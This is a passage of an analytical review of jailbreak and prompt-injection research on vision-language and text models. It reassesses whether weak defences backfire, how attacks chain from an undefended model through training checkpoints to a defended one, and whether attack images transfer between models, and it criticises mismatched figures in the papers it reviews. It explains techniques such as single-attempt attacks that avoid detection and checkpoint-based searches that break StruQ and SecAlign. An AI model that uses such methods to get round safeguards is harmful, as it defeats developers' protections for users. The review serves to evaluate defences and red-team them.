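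The Defense2Attack paper doesn't give the number of training requests. If there were 100, training would take 200 × 100 = 20,000 answers from the target model. Defense2Attack saves at most four attempts per request compared with BAP, so the attacker would have to send at least 5,000 requests to save as many answers as training used. The four test sets together contain 3,820 requests. The attacker would need to send more than 5,000 if the training set were larger or if BAP usually succeeds before its fifth attempt.

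If preparation takes effort F and each request then takes effort c, an attacker who sends M requests spends an average of F/M + c on each. For a single question, F dominates and BAP takes far less effort. The preparation per request becomes negligible for an attacker with many thousands of requests, or for a group that shares one image and one generator.

Needing only one attempt helps an attacker avoid detection, regardless of the total. The attacker can prepare on a private copy of an open model, so a company that looks for users who keep rephrasing a refused request would see several tries from BAP and only one from Defense2Attack. It is fair to say that Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of visible attempts, but whether their method is more efficient depends on who is attacking and how often.

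### Figures that do not match

Some of the numbers in the preprint conflict. The most serious case is MiniGPT-4 on Harmful Instructions, where one copy of the preprint gives Defense2Attack 22.50% instead of 70%. If 22.50% is correct, the full attack did no better than plain requests on this model and scored 25 points below VAA.

The 22.50% figure is probably a misprint. Zhao and colleagues write that their attack beat VAA on every model, by an average of 20 points. If the figure is 70%, the average lead is 21.7 points. If it is 22.50%, the average lead is 5.8 points and VAA wins on MiniGPT-4. The plain-request rate in the same column is also 22.50%, so somebody may have copied the wrong cell.

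The other discrepancies are small:

- The text gives a lead of over 20 points over BAP on all three open models. The table gives 21, 18 and 19.
- On LLaVA, the text puts the lead over one image attack at 10 points, and the table at 6.
- InstructBLIP's 78.87% on RedTeam-2K is impossible if the test used all 2,000 requests, since it would take 1,577.4 successes.

Zhao and colleagues appear to have reused old measurements for other attacks as well as BAP. All 18 of their scores for earlier attacks on the open models are identical to the undefended scores in the BlueSuffix paper, and they don't say whether the judge's instructions and the 100 AdvBench requests stayed the same.

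The two papers may also have averaged their scores differently. The BlueSuffix paper gives each of MM-SafetyBench's 13 topics equal weight in its average. Defense2Attack's scores correspond to 1,379, 1,343 and 1,297 successes out of 1,680, which suggests that the team pooled all the questions this time. BAP's scores of 61.02% and 58.48% don't correspond to a whole number of successes. Without BAP's results by topic, we can't tell which attack benefits from the mismatch. None of this changes the 40-point effect of rewriting, but differences of a few points between attacks aren't very reliable.

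### An experiment that would settle it

The test needs four versions of each request:

| | No safety talk | Safety talk |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Plain | Plain plus safety talk |
| Request rewritten by GPT-4o | Neutral rewrite | Defensive rewrite |

The main comparison is between the two rewrites. The top row shows whether safety talk has an effect by itself or only in combination with a disguise. All four versions should use the same unaltered image, no suffix and one attempt, so that none of these can account for a difference in results.

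Each kind of rewrite needs several sets of instructions, perhaps ten, and the defensive and neutral sets should be similar in length and detail. With only one set of each kind, the experiment would compare two particular sets of instructions and have the same problem that Maple and colleagues found in PAIR. It should test whether defensive sets beat neutral ones on average by more than the sets within each group differ from one another.

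People who don't know which version produced each answer should label a sample from each group. This would show whether GPT-4o makes different mistakes on answers that talk a lot about safety. The results should also be reported by topic, because they depend heavily on whether an opinion about tax counts as harmful.

The existing benchmarks are large enough for this comparison. Because every request appears in both versions, the comparison uses only the requests where the two rewrites lead to different outcomes. If that happens for 30% of requests, about 940 requests give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and MM-SafetyBench has 1,680. Zhao and colleagues already have the models, the judge and the defensive instructions, so the main extra work is writing neutral instructions and paying for the labels.

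If the defensive rewrites beat the other kind by 15 points across most sets of instructions, the claim would be right, and developers would have good reason to study how their models react when users talk about safety. If the two kinds tied, the result would show only that GPT-4o is good at rewriting harmful requests, which would still be a problem for developers but would have nothing to do with weak defences.

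## Can a weak defence make a model easier to jailbreak?

Adding a safety prompt or an input filter seldom makes a VLM easier to jailbreak, and when it does, the rise in attack success rate is usually tiny. A 2026 audit of text models reports that defences backfired in more than a third of its comparisons, but many of these backfires are probably not real.

### Fixed attacks on older VLMs

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared BlueSuffix with six other defences under five attacks. Nobody had tuned the attacks to the defences, so the results are a poor guide to how the defences would hold up against a determined attacker. But fixed attacks are suitable for detecting whether a defence backfires. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on LLaVA-1.5 for each defence used alone. R2D2, CAT and VLGuard all retrain the model.

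| Attack | None | Image cleaning | Safety prompt | R2D2 | CAT | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA (image) | 57.5 | 42.5 | 50 | 17.5 | 5 | 10 |
| ImgJP (image) | 75 | 45 | 34 | 63 | 17 | 57 |
| GCG (text) | 60 | 59 | 21 | 35 | 7 | 58 |
| AutoDAN (text) | 80 | 80 | 27 | 26 | 30 | 71 |
| BAP (both) | 61.02 | 32.47 | 28.36 | 46.55 | 41.85 | 21.67 |

Each of these defences is weak against at least one type of attack, but none raises the attack success rate above the undefended level. VLGuard, for example, stops most VAA attacks but almost no GCG attacks.

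Zhao and colleagues report 131 success rates with some defence in place across four models, and only three exceed the undefended rate, each by a single request. Two of the three are on Gemini with image cleaning and a safety prompt together, where the attack succeeded on 5 requests out of 40 instead of 4 in one case, and on 2 instead of 1 in the other. The third is on InstructBLIP with image cleaning alone, where AutoDAN succeeded on 61 requests out of 100 instead of 60.

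AutoDAN and GCG change only the text, so cleaning the image should make almost no difference to them. In eight comparisons over four models, the number of successful attacks changes by between −2 and +1. The InstructBLIP result is therefore about what one would expect from running the same test twice.

A defence can still make a model easier to jailbreak on one kind of request without this showing in the overall rate. BlueSuffix, for example, made MiniGPT-4 slightly easier to jailbreak on financial questions. The models tested are also old, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash.

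### Which defences lower the refusal rate?

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 13 single defences on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They used harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and from MOSSBench, a benchmark built mainly to catch models that refuse harmless requests. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry", so a backfire appears as a fall in the refusal rate. Each defence has four results, one for each model and benchmark:

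| Kind of defence | Results | Refusal rate below undefended level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 12 | 0 |
| Safety training or safer decoding | 12 | 1 |
| Rewriting the request | 12 | 2 |
| Random changes to the image or text | 16 | 10 |

A quarter of the results are worse than having no defence, but none by more than 5 percentage points. Most of these worse results come from defences that make random changes. The largest fall came from randomly swapping words in the request, which cut the smaller model's refusals on MM-SafetyBench from 6% to 1%. With 634 requests, this is too large to be chance, but the undefended model refused so few requests that there was little safety to lose. Swapping words may also make the model give a useless answer, which a search for apologies would count as compliance. On the larger model, the same defence raised refusals from 10% to 13%.

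Long and colleagues offer an explanation of why kinds of defence differ. They asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse each request, and took the probability it gave to "refuse". For each defence, they then calculated

mean shift = average refusal probability with the defence − average without it,

separately for harmful and harmless requests. They also measured whether the defence moved the two groups further apart.

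Safety prompts and safety training mainly made models more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, which Long and colleagues call a "safety shift". This shift therefore seldom backfires, but ordinary users have more of their requests refused. On MOSSBench, safety training raised the larger model's refusals of harmful requests from 30% to 49% and cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 96% to 88%.

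In rewriting, the model first described the image or stated the purpose of the request, then answered with that text in its context. This instead moved the two groups apart, so the model seemed better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones ("harmfulness discrimination"). Long and colleagues accept that rewriting helps less with requests that conceal their harm. Random changes had little of either effect.

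The explanation fits the table, but it relies on the model's predictions about itself. LLaVA refused more often when asked to judge requests than when asked to answer them. Across defences, the two refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean both ranked the defences in the same order. Rewriting also helped less in real answers than the probabilities suggest. Describing the image first raised the smaller model's refusals on MM-SafetyBench from 6% to 9% and lowered the larger model's on MOSSBench from 30% to 27%. That drop is about six requests and could easily be chance.

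### A judge can hide a backfire or invent one

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) asked why very simple defences score so well on VLM benchmarks. For example, training LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard's safety data cut the success rate of FigStep, an attack that puts written instructions in an image, from 90.4% to zero.

Part of the answer is that the defended models refuse too much. When Guo and colleagues asked them to describe safe pictures, the models often declined. Long and colleagues found that after training on VLGuard alone, the smaller LLaVA refused every harmful request from MM-SafetyBench but answered only 9% of the harmless ones. Mixing in ordinary training data raised this to 43%. A model that refuses nearly everything is of little use, even though it will hardly ever show a backfire.

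The scoring method can also make a defence look better than it is. Guo and colleagues tested a fake defence that told the model to apologise after answering. FigStep's measured success rate fell almost to zero because the keyword search counted the apology as a refusal. On harmless questions, one recent model apologised every time but lost only a little accuracy, so it was clearly still answering. A defence like this could make answers more harmful and still get an excellent score.

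Keyword judging can also overstate how often attacks succeed. Guo and colleagues used text models to screen requests, and tried adding a written description of the image. On one part of the VLGuard test set, the measured success rate against Qwen2.5 rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. When they read the answers, they found that Qwen2.5 often declined harmful requests in words that were not on the keyword list. They also compared keyword judging with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and the two agreed about as often as they would by chance.

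In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, the most recent broad comparison of VLM defences, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) use a fuller score that covers how harmful an answer is, whether it addresses the original request, and how detailed it is. This would distinguish a dangerous answer from a confused reply to a scrambled question. Their benchmark includes 15 defences and 18 models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They report that some defences greatly reduce harm but make the model less helpful, while others keep it helpful but leave it partly vulnerable. These drawbacks are normal for a weak defence, and much less alarming than a defence that makes the model easier to jailbreak.

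### The 2026 audit of text models

The best-known case for backfiring may become Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They took six defences that act on the user's input and ran them on six open text models, with jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. The attackers did not know which defence was in place and did not adapt to it. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the five defences that they tested on single messages:

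| Model | None | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

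(The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues tested it against attacks spread over several messages, where the average ASR was 42.1%, but they didn't run those attacks without the monitor. Their table sets this figure against the single-message baseline and shows a rise of 28.8 points, which reflects the different attacks and says nothing about backfiring.)

Eleven of the 30 results with a defence are worse than the same model's result without one. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, and that for single messages the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence. The conclusion about models is convincing, because four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defence, and no defence brought Granite close to that.

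The eleven backfires are less convincing. In 20 of the 30 comparisons, the model started with an ASR of zero, so the rate could only rise or stay the same. In the other ten, on Phi-4 and Granite, it fell six times and rose four times.

Some of the rises also can't be effects of the defence. The perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how unusual a request's text is, and blocks the request if the text is too unusual. It can block an attack that would have succeeded, but it can't make Gemma answer a request it would have refused. Yet the attack success rate on Gemma rose from 0 to 5% with the filter in place. The most likely reason is that models choose their words partly at random, so running the same jailbreaks again gives slightly different results.

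Erase-and-Check, as Pratap and colleagues describe it, also only decides whether to block a request. It deletes stretches of text from the end of the request, runs each shortened version through a safety filter, and flags the request if the filter classifies any of them as harmful. Its three rises, including DeepSeek's from 0 to 11%, therefore need another explanation, perhaps a difference in how the model ran or in what it received. With the perplexity filter's two rises, five of the eleven need another explanation.

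The remaining six all occur under defences that alter the request, and the largest is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. If the defence had no effect, a gap of that size would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence from a single planned comparison, but the audit has 30, and Pratap and colleagues say they don't correct for this. A standard correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.17%, and Phi-4's 3% is well above that. The clearest effect of any defence in the audit is protective. Granite falls from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing, a gap that would turn up by chance less than 0.01% of the time, so it passes the corrected threshold.

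The tests may be too strict because they treat the jailbreaks in each condition as separate samples, although the same 100 went to Phi-4 both times. Chance would be very unlikely to produce the increase if 14 jailbreaks started to work under SmoothLLM and none stopped working, but it could plausibly do so if 34 started and 20 stopped. The totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require comparing the results for each jailbreak. Running the undefended model several times would also help, since it would show how much the success rate varies between runs.

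### How could a defence help the attack?

SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a request, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the answers. It was designed to stop attacks that end in machine-generated gibberish, which a few changed characters can ruin. A role-play scenario, however, keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the errors may instead disrupt the model's refusals, because its safety training used clean text. A model that refuses firmly would still refuse, while one near the borderline might comply. If so, adding more noise should further weaken the refusals of borderline models, which would be easy to test.

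The vote can also do damage by itself. Let α be the chance that the attack fails on any one copy. If a tie counts as a refusal, the vote stops the attack with probability

Σ C(10, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(10 − t), summed from t = 5 to t = 10.

If a single answer has a 70% chance of being a refusal (α = 0.7), voting raises that chance to 95%. If α = 0.3, voting halves it to 15%. Voting therefore makes a jailbreak that usually fails less likely to succeed, but makes one that usually works more likely to succeed.

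Voting explains at most part of Phi-4's rise. A vote of ten multiplies any jailbreak's chance of success by no more than about 1.23, which would take Phi-4 from 24% to roughly 30%. The undefended model answered each jailbreak only once, so a fairer comparison would have taken a vote of its answers to ten unaltered copies of each jailbreak. Any remaining difference would then be due to the changed characters.

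Rewriting can go wrong here, as it did in BlueSuffix's text purifier, because the harmful meaning survives. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the words and has the same model fill the gaps fluently. The natural way to complete a damaged role-play scenario is to restore it. On Granite, the hidden words apparently included enough of the scenario to make many attacks fail, while the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose by 12 points, which could be chance. Semantic Smoothing paraphrases the request, which may produce a wording that the model has not learned to refuse. Attack success rose on both vulnerable models, by 8 and 6.5 points, but either rise could be chance.

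A sharper example comes from a VLM. Long and colleagues also tested their defences on a small sample from JailBreakV, which includes attacks that argue for a harmful request in persuasive language. Without a defence, the smaller LLaVA refused 62% of the persuasive attacks. When it first described the image and then answered with the description as a hint, it refused 8%. The percentages imply a drop from 8 refusals to 1, out of 13 attacks. Taken alone, that drop is hard to attribute to chance, but it is also one of the worst results in a table of well over a hundred. The larger LLaVA went from 10 refusals to 8.

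Pratap and colleagues trace all the failures in their audit to an assumption that did not hold. This explains why the defences failed to protect, but a failed assumption doesn't by itself make anything worse. The perplexity filter assumes that attacks look strange, and these looked normal, so its perplexity test never flagged one. Erase-and-Check assumes that the harmful part sits at the end, and its average ASR was 13.16% whether it deleted a tenth of the request or half. If a filter blocks a share b of the attacks that would have succeeded, the ASR goes from s to

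s × (1 − b),

and the worst possible case is b = 0, where nothing changes. To do actual harm against a fixed set of attacks, a defence has to alter what the model reads or how it arrives at its answer.

Most of these defences are still harmless. The model did no worse with a safety prompt than without one in any of the 36 results from Zhao and colleagues' table and Long and colleagues' main tests. The risk seems to come mainly from defences that use noise or rewriting.

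### What a backfire is not

The evidence suggests that a weak defence occasionally makes a particular model easier to jailbreak, or a particular kind of attack more successful, but the effect is usually small. There is no good estimate of how often this happens, because the studies use different judges and almost never repeat the undefended run. Current VLMs, where the question matters most, have the least evidence. Developers can check their own systems with little effort by sending a few hundred known jailbreaks once with the defence on and twice with it off, so that the two undefended runs show how much the results vary by chance.

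When a defence backfires, attackers can send the same jailbreak as before, perhaps without knowing that there is a defence, and it works more often. This differs from helping them search for new jailbreaks, which involves reacting to what they see and changing their input. That help should be measured by how much effort they need to find a jailbreak that works, which a success rate over a fixed list can't show. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved the success of known jailbreaks against Granite, but that result doesn't show whether an attacker who could watch the defence at work would find new ones sooner.

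When a defence backfires, the harm can also continue after the defence is withdrawn. Once attackers do the rewriting themselves, as in the later attack by Zhao and colleagues, withdrawing a rewriting defence no longer helps the developer.

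## Does breaking a weaker version help to break a stronger one?

Breaking a weaker version of a text model can help a great deal in breaking a stronger one, if the two are very similar. Nobody seems to have tested this properly on a VLM.

An attacker facing a strong defence can search for a jailbreak directly, or break a weaker version of the same model first and continue from there. Starting with the weaker version reduces the total work only if it saves more work on the stronger version than the attacker spent on the weaker one.

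### When is the detour cheaper?

Suppose that each try against the stronger version succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A direct search then takes 1/p tries on average. Breaking the weaker version takes 1/w tries, where w is the chance of success there. If each further try from that starting point succeeds against the stronger version with probability q, the second stage takes another 1/q tries. The detour is therefore cheaper when

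1/w + 1/q < 1/p.

Suppose each try has a chance p = 0.001 of breaking the stronger version and w = 0.1 of breaking the weaker one. A direct search then takes 1,000 tries on average. If starting from the weaker version's jailbreak raises the chance of breaking the stronger one to q = 0.01, the detour takes 10 + 100 = 110 tries. If q is only 0.001, the first jailbreak doesn't help, and the detour takes 1,010 tries. If the first jailbreak is misleading and q falls to 0.0005, the detour takes 2,010.

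In this example, the weaker version is so easy to break that breaking it first saves effort overall if q is at least about 1% higher than p. But q can't be inferred from how easy the weaker version is to break. An attacker could break a very weak version in one try and learn nothing useful about the strong one.

Breaking a weaker version first takes at least two tries, one on each version, so it can't take fewer tries on average than a direct attack that succeeds at least half the time. Zhao and colleagues' prepared attack already worked about four times in five against three open VLMs, so there was little to gain from breaking a weaker version first.

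This model is only an illustration. Among other things, it ignores the following:

- Real searches learn from their failures, so tries are not independent.
- Requests differ in difficulty. If some can never succeed, the average number of tries has no limit.
- Tries differ in risk, because a company can't see those that an attacker makes on a private copy.
- The attacker has to obtain the weaker version, or make it.
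- One success on the weaker version may serve as the start for many requests, which spreads its cost.

### The closest direct test

The best evidence comes from prompt injection, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the model follows the instruction hidden in it instead. This is a failure even if the instruction is harmless in itself, because the model obeys the attacker rather than the user.

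In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) tested two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore any instruction in the data. StruQ uses examples of correct answers, with markers that separate the user's instruction from the data. SecAlign goes further and trains the model to prefer the correct answer to one that follows the injected instruction.

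Such training changes a model gradually, and developers can save checkpoints (copies of the model from part-way through). Yang and colleagues attacked these checkpoints in sequence, using the attack on each one as the starting point for the next, up to the finished model.

They applied each defence to three open text models and attacked 50 prompts in each case. The hidden instruction told the model to print a particular harmless word, and an attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. This avoids most of the judging problems in jailbreak studies. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

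| Defence | Model | Direct search, 500 steps | Direct search, same allowance as via checkpoints | Via checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B | 26 | 50 | 100 |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 88 | 90 | 100 |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B | 48 | 52 | 90 |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B | 6 | 12 | 88 |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B | 18 | 22 | 96 |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B | 32 | 32 | 84 |

Against SecAlign, direct search mostly failed, while searching through checkpoints mostly succeeded. With Llama, direct search succeeded on 6 of 50 prompts (95% interval 6% to 24%) and the checkpoint search on 44 (76% to 94%), so chance can't explain the gap. Against StruQ with Mistral, direct search already worked nine times in ten, and searching through checkpoints added little.

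The abstract describes these results as a rise from "near zero" to as high as 96%. This is fair for SecAlign on Llama and Mistral, if one starts from the 0% and 1% that its developers had reported. It doesn't fit StruQ. StruQ's developers reported an ASR of 15% on Mistral, but Yang and colleagues got 88% with the same kind of direct attack. They found that the original code built its attacks with one prompt layout and tested them with another, which probably made the defence look stronger than it was. So of the 85 points between the published 15% and the final 100%, 73 had nothing to do with stepping stones. (They also give two figures for direct search on Llama with StruQ, 26% in one table and 42% in another. Both are far below 100%.)

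### Did direct search get a fair chance?

A search that visits a hundred checkpoints might succeed only because it runs for longer. To control for this, the middle column of results shows the direct search when it could take as many steps on each prompt as the search through checkpoints had used. A step takes about the same amount of compute in both. On SecAlign, the extra steps added at most 6 points.

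One weakness of the comparison is that some direct searches may have used less than their allowance. Both searches stopped attacking a model after a long stretch without progress. The search through checkpoints then moved on to the next checkpoint, but the direct search presumably ended. A better baseline would have restarted from a new point whenever it stopped making progress. Yang and colleagues did try random restarts, but apparently with only 500 steps in total, and the ASR stayed at 6%.

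Even so, restarts would have to help a great deal to close the gap. Yang and colleagues also gave the full allowance to three improved versions of direct search against Llama with SecAlign. The best reached 16%, compared with 88% for the search that went through checkpoints.

Two smaller tests suggest that the result doesn't depend on one instruction or one search method. With 20 different hidden instructions, the search through checkpoints succeeded on 80%, compared with 15% for a direct search with the same allowance. With another search algorithm, the rates on 20 prompts were 80% and 0%. However, both tests used the same defended Llama.

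Searching from easy to hard is an older idea. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with an easier request to the same model rather than a weaker defence. When Yang and colleagues tried this kind of start against SecAlign, it raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 6% to 16% within 500 steps. Almost any head start seems to help a little, but starting from a slightly weaker version of the same model helps much more.

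### Why the versions have to be close

Mathematicians call the general technique homotopy optimisation. *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) describes a family of problems H(x, t), where t = 0 is an easy problem and t = 1 is the target problem. One solves the easy problem first, then increases t, starting each new search from the previous solution. This works well if the solution moves only a little each time.

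For attacks on a language model, write f(s; θ) for the log of the probability that a model with weights θ gives the attacker's chosen answer to the text s. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δ, then

f(s; θ + Δ) ≈ f(s; θ) + Δ · ∇f(s; θ),

where ∇f is the rate at which f changes with the weights. Defensive training should make the last term negative, so old attacks get worse. But if Δ is small they get only slightly worse, and a small repair may be enough to restore them. If Δ is large, the approximation breaks down, and an old attack may be no better than a random start. In terms of the cost model, q has then fallen to p.

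Yang and colleagues offer this argument only as a heuristic. It depends on the best attack changing gradually as the model changes, which is far from certain for text because words change in discrete steps. The best attack on one version might have nothing in common with the best attack on the next.

Their measurements do support it. With several stops on the way, the detour costs 1/w plus a further 1/q for every later stop. Adding stops brings neighbouring versions closer together and raises each q, but every stop costs at least one try. We should therefore expect too few stops to fail and too many to waste effort. These are the results for 20 prompts on Llama with SecAlign. The last column divides the average number of steps by the success rate:

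| Checkpoints used | ASR (%) | Average steps per prompt | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 798 | 3,990 |
| 12 | 45 | 1,213 | 2,696 |
| 29 | 90 | 1,475 | 1,639 |
| 64 | 100 | 2,033 | 2,033 |
| 898 | 100 | 4,228 | 4,228 |

The number of steps per success is lowest with 29 checkpoints, although 20 prompts are too few to locate the minimum exactly. Direct search with 500 steps per prompt broke only the 3 easiest of 50 prompts, at roughly 8,000 steps per success. Going through checkpoints broke nearly every prompt and, at best, took about a fifth as many steps per success.

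The spacing of the checkpoints matters as well as their number. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints gave an ASR of 65%, compared with 45% for the twelve in the table, which Yang and colleagues chose in a different way. With 20 prompts, that difference could be chance. But they also found that most of the effort went on a stretch early in training, when the defence was changing the model fastest, which is where one would expect an old attack to need the most repair.

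Another measurement shows that progress against the intermediate versions carried over to the finished model. Yang and colleagues tested the attacks found at each checkpoint on the finished model and measured which parts of the input most influenced its answer. Attacks from the first few checkpoints made little difference, but later ones steadily shifted influence from the user's request to the hidden instruction, even before the search reached the finished model. The researchers averaged only over attacks that eventually succeeded, so the shift may look smoother than it would in a typical search.

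*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a text model's internal representations predict fairly well which jailbreaks will also work on versions of the model that have been trained further. This also suggests that further training does not completely change the relevant parts of the model.

### Attackers without the checkpoints

Developers seldom publish their checkpoints, so the attacker in the audit has an advantage that outsiders normally lack. Yang and colleagues argue that the weaknesses still matter, and they offer two results as support.

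The attack needed only the published weights of the undefended and the defended Llama. Without any real checkpoints, it worked on 18 of 20 prompts and took about 1,200 steps on average. This is bad news for anyone who releases a defended version of an open model, because the undefended version is usually public too. An attacker on a closed model, however, has neither set of weights.

The second result concerns attacks that work on many prompts. These matter because a real attacker who plants an instruction in a web page doesn't know what the user will ask. The search through checkpoints found a single text that worked on 75% of 198 new prompts, while direct search with the same budget found one that worked on none. The text from the checkpoint search also succeeded 64% of the time against a separately released Llama model with a related defence. Texts found on Mistral or Qwen never worked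 against that Llama model.

Yang and colleagues point out that other researchers have since broken these defences by different means. Breaking a weaker version can therefore reveal a weakness early, but the weakness is in the finished model, and an attacker may find it without the weaker version.

All of these searches began with the undefended model, which attackers would still have if a developer decided against a weak defence for fear of giving them a stepping stone. A weak defence could at most add an intermediate step on the way to a stronger one. If a company publishes a lightly defended model, then trains it further and publishes a better defended one, the earlier release might help attackers break the later one, but nobody has tested this on a real series of releases. Public releases are usually few and far apart, and with five checkpoints (including the undefended and finished models)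 the attack broke 4 out of 20 prompts, or 20%, which is hardly distinguishable from the 12% for direct search.

The developer, however, has every checkpoint. At about 3 seconds per step on a high-end chip, searching through 64 checkpoints takes less than two hours per prompt, so testing a few dozen prompts before a release is practical.

Attacks found via checkpoints may also be useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained the defended Llama further on 30 prompts that contained successful attacks, then attacked it again on 20 others. The ASR via checkpoints fell from 100% to 50%, compared with 85% after training on attacks from direct search. This gives developers a reason to run the search themselves, although a rate of 50% is still poor. The hidden instruction was also the same in training and testing, so the model may have learned to resist that instruction more than attacks in general.

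### From prompt injection to VLM jailbreaks

StruQ and SecAlign protect text models against prompt injection, and results for them may not apply to safety training. A model with either defence will still print the attacker's word if the user asks for it, because it has learned only to ignore the request when it comes from somewhere other than the user. A jailbreak has to obtain an answer that the model should not give to anyone, and safety training might change the model more deeply or in more varied ways. If so, neighbouring versions would be less alike in the ways that affect whether breaking one helps to break the next.

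Yang and colleagues include a small test of jailbreaks against a Llama model with additional safety training. The attack success rate rose from 56% with direct search to 68% with search via checkpoints. A second measure, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully an answer meets the harmful request, rose from 0.34 to 0.50. But direct search got only 500 steps in this test, so the extra searching done via checkpoints might account for the whole difference.

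A second study, *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025), provides the missing control by comparing attacks with equal numbers of search steps. Going through weakened versions of the model raised the ASR from 37.5% to 99.5% on Llama 2 and from 47% to 76.5% on Llama 3. With 200 requests per model, these gains are much too large to be chance. However, the researchers made the weakened versions themselves, and the step counts leave out that work. The result therefore shows that a suitable weakened version can help to jailbreak a text model, but not that a weak defence somebody has deployed would help in the same way.

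For VLMs, the closest evidence is about whether an attack made for one version works unchanged on another. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary attack images made for an open VLM worked 24% to 71% of the time after safety training that left the image encoder unchanged, but never after training that changed it. Images designed to transfer between versions still worked at least 86% of the time.

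The results for ordinary images fit the idea that nearness matters, and they suggest that for image attacks nearness depends heavily on the encoder. The results for specially designed images show that an attacker can sometimes prepare for a change without seeing it. But neither set of results measures q. An image that fails on the stronger version might need only a small repair or might be useless as a starting point, and the only way to find out is to continue the search from it.

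Starting from an attack on a weaker version may help more with images than with text. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attack can always be adjusted slightly, and it is more plausible that the best attack changes gradually as the defence gets stronger. But continuity also makes it easier to search for an attack on the stronger version directly, which leaves less effort to save. Only comparing the two methods on a VLM with equal effort could show which effect matters more.

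## Do jailbreaks carry over from weakly to strongly protected models?

Attack images made on a weakly protected VLM seldom work on a strongly protected one, unless the two models are nearly identical or the attacker designs the image to transfer. The wording of an attack prompt can carry over better than an image. Defense2Attack's success against Gemini seems to come mostly from its wording, but producing it did not require a weak model.

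An attacker can practise unseen on an open model, but the practice pays off only if the resulting attack also works on the closed model that is the real target. Let t be its success rate there, and s the best rate that the attacker could have reached without practising on a weak model. The weak model is then worth

t − s

percentage points to the attacker. It is easy to forget s. An attack that succeeds half the time on the closed model owes nothing to the weak one if the attacker could have written it anyway.

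Text jailbreaks may also transfer differently from image jailbreaks. Models trained on similar text tend to process the same words in similar ways, but their image encoders and projectors differ, so a pixel change that strongly affects one language model may have no effect on another.

### Forty models, almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built. They made attack images for 30 of these models, one model at a time, and tried each image on the others. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and how helpful the answers were. This score isn't an attack success rate (ASR), so the results can't be compared directly with those from other studies.

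Each image jailbroke the model it was made for but no other. This was true even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. An image made for eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group.

The researchers then tried easier cases, including four VLMs that had started out identical and differed only in their training data. An image made for the first raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. Images also transferred somewhat between checkpoints of one model, but less as training continued. An image didn't transfer at all to a variant whose developers had first trained the projector alone, then trained it together with the language model.

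Attacking eight models closely related to the target at the same time worked much better, and brought the score on the target close to the maximum, except again for the variant with the separately trained projector. But an attacker trying to jailbreak a closed commercial model is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues made a serious effort to create attack images that transfer between models, and mostly failed. They don't claim that such images are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods.

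### Why might images fail where words succeed?

One explanation is that the projector matters most. The variant that resisted every image differed from related models mainly in how its projector was trained.

Another possible explanation is that there are so many possible images that a search can nearly always find one that exploits the quirks of one particular model, without finding a weakness that models share. The researchers roughly estimate that a short piece of attack text has at most 10^100 possible versions, while a 512 × 512 image has about 10^2,000,000. This explanation fits the observation that jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

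Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed the projector explanation into a theory. Suppose a model's output for an input x is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

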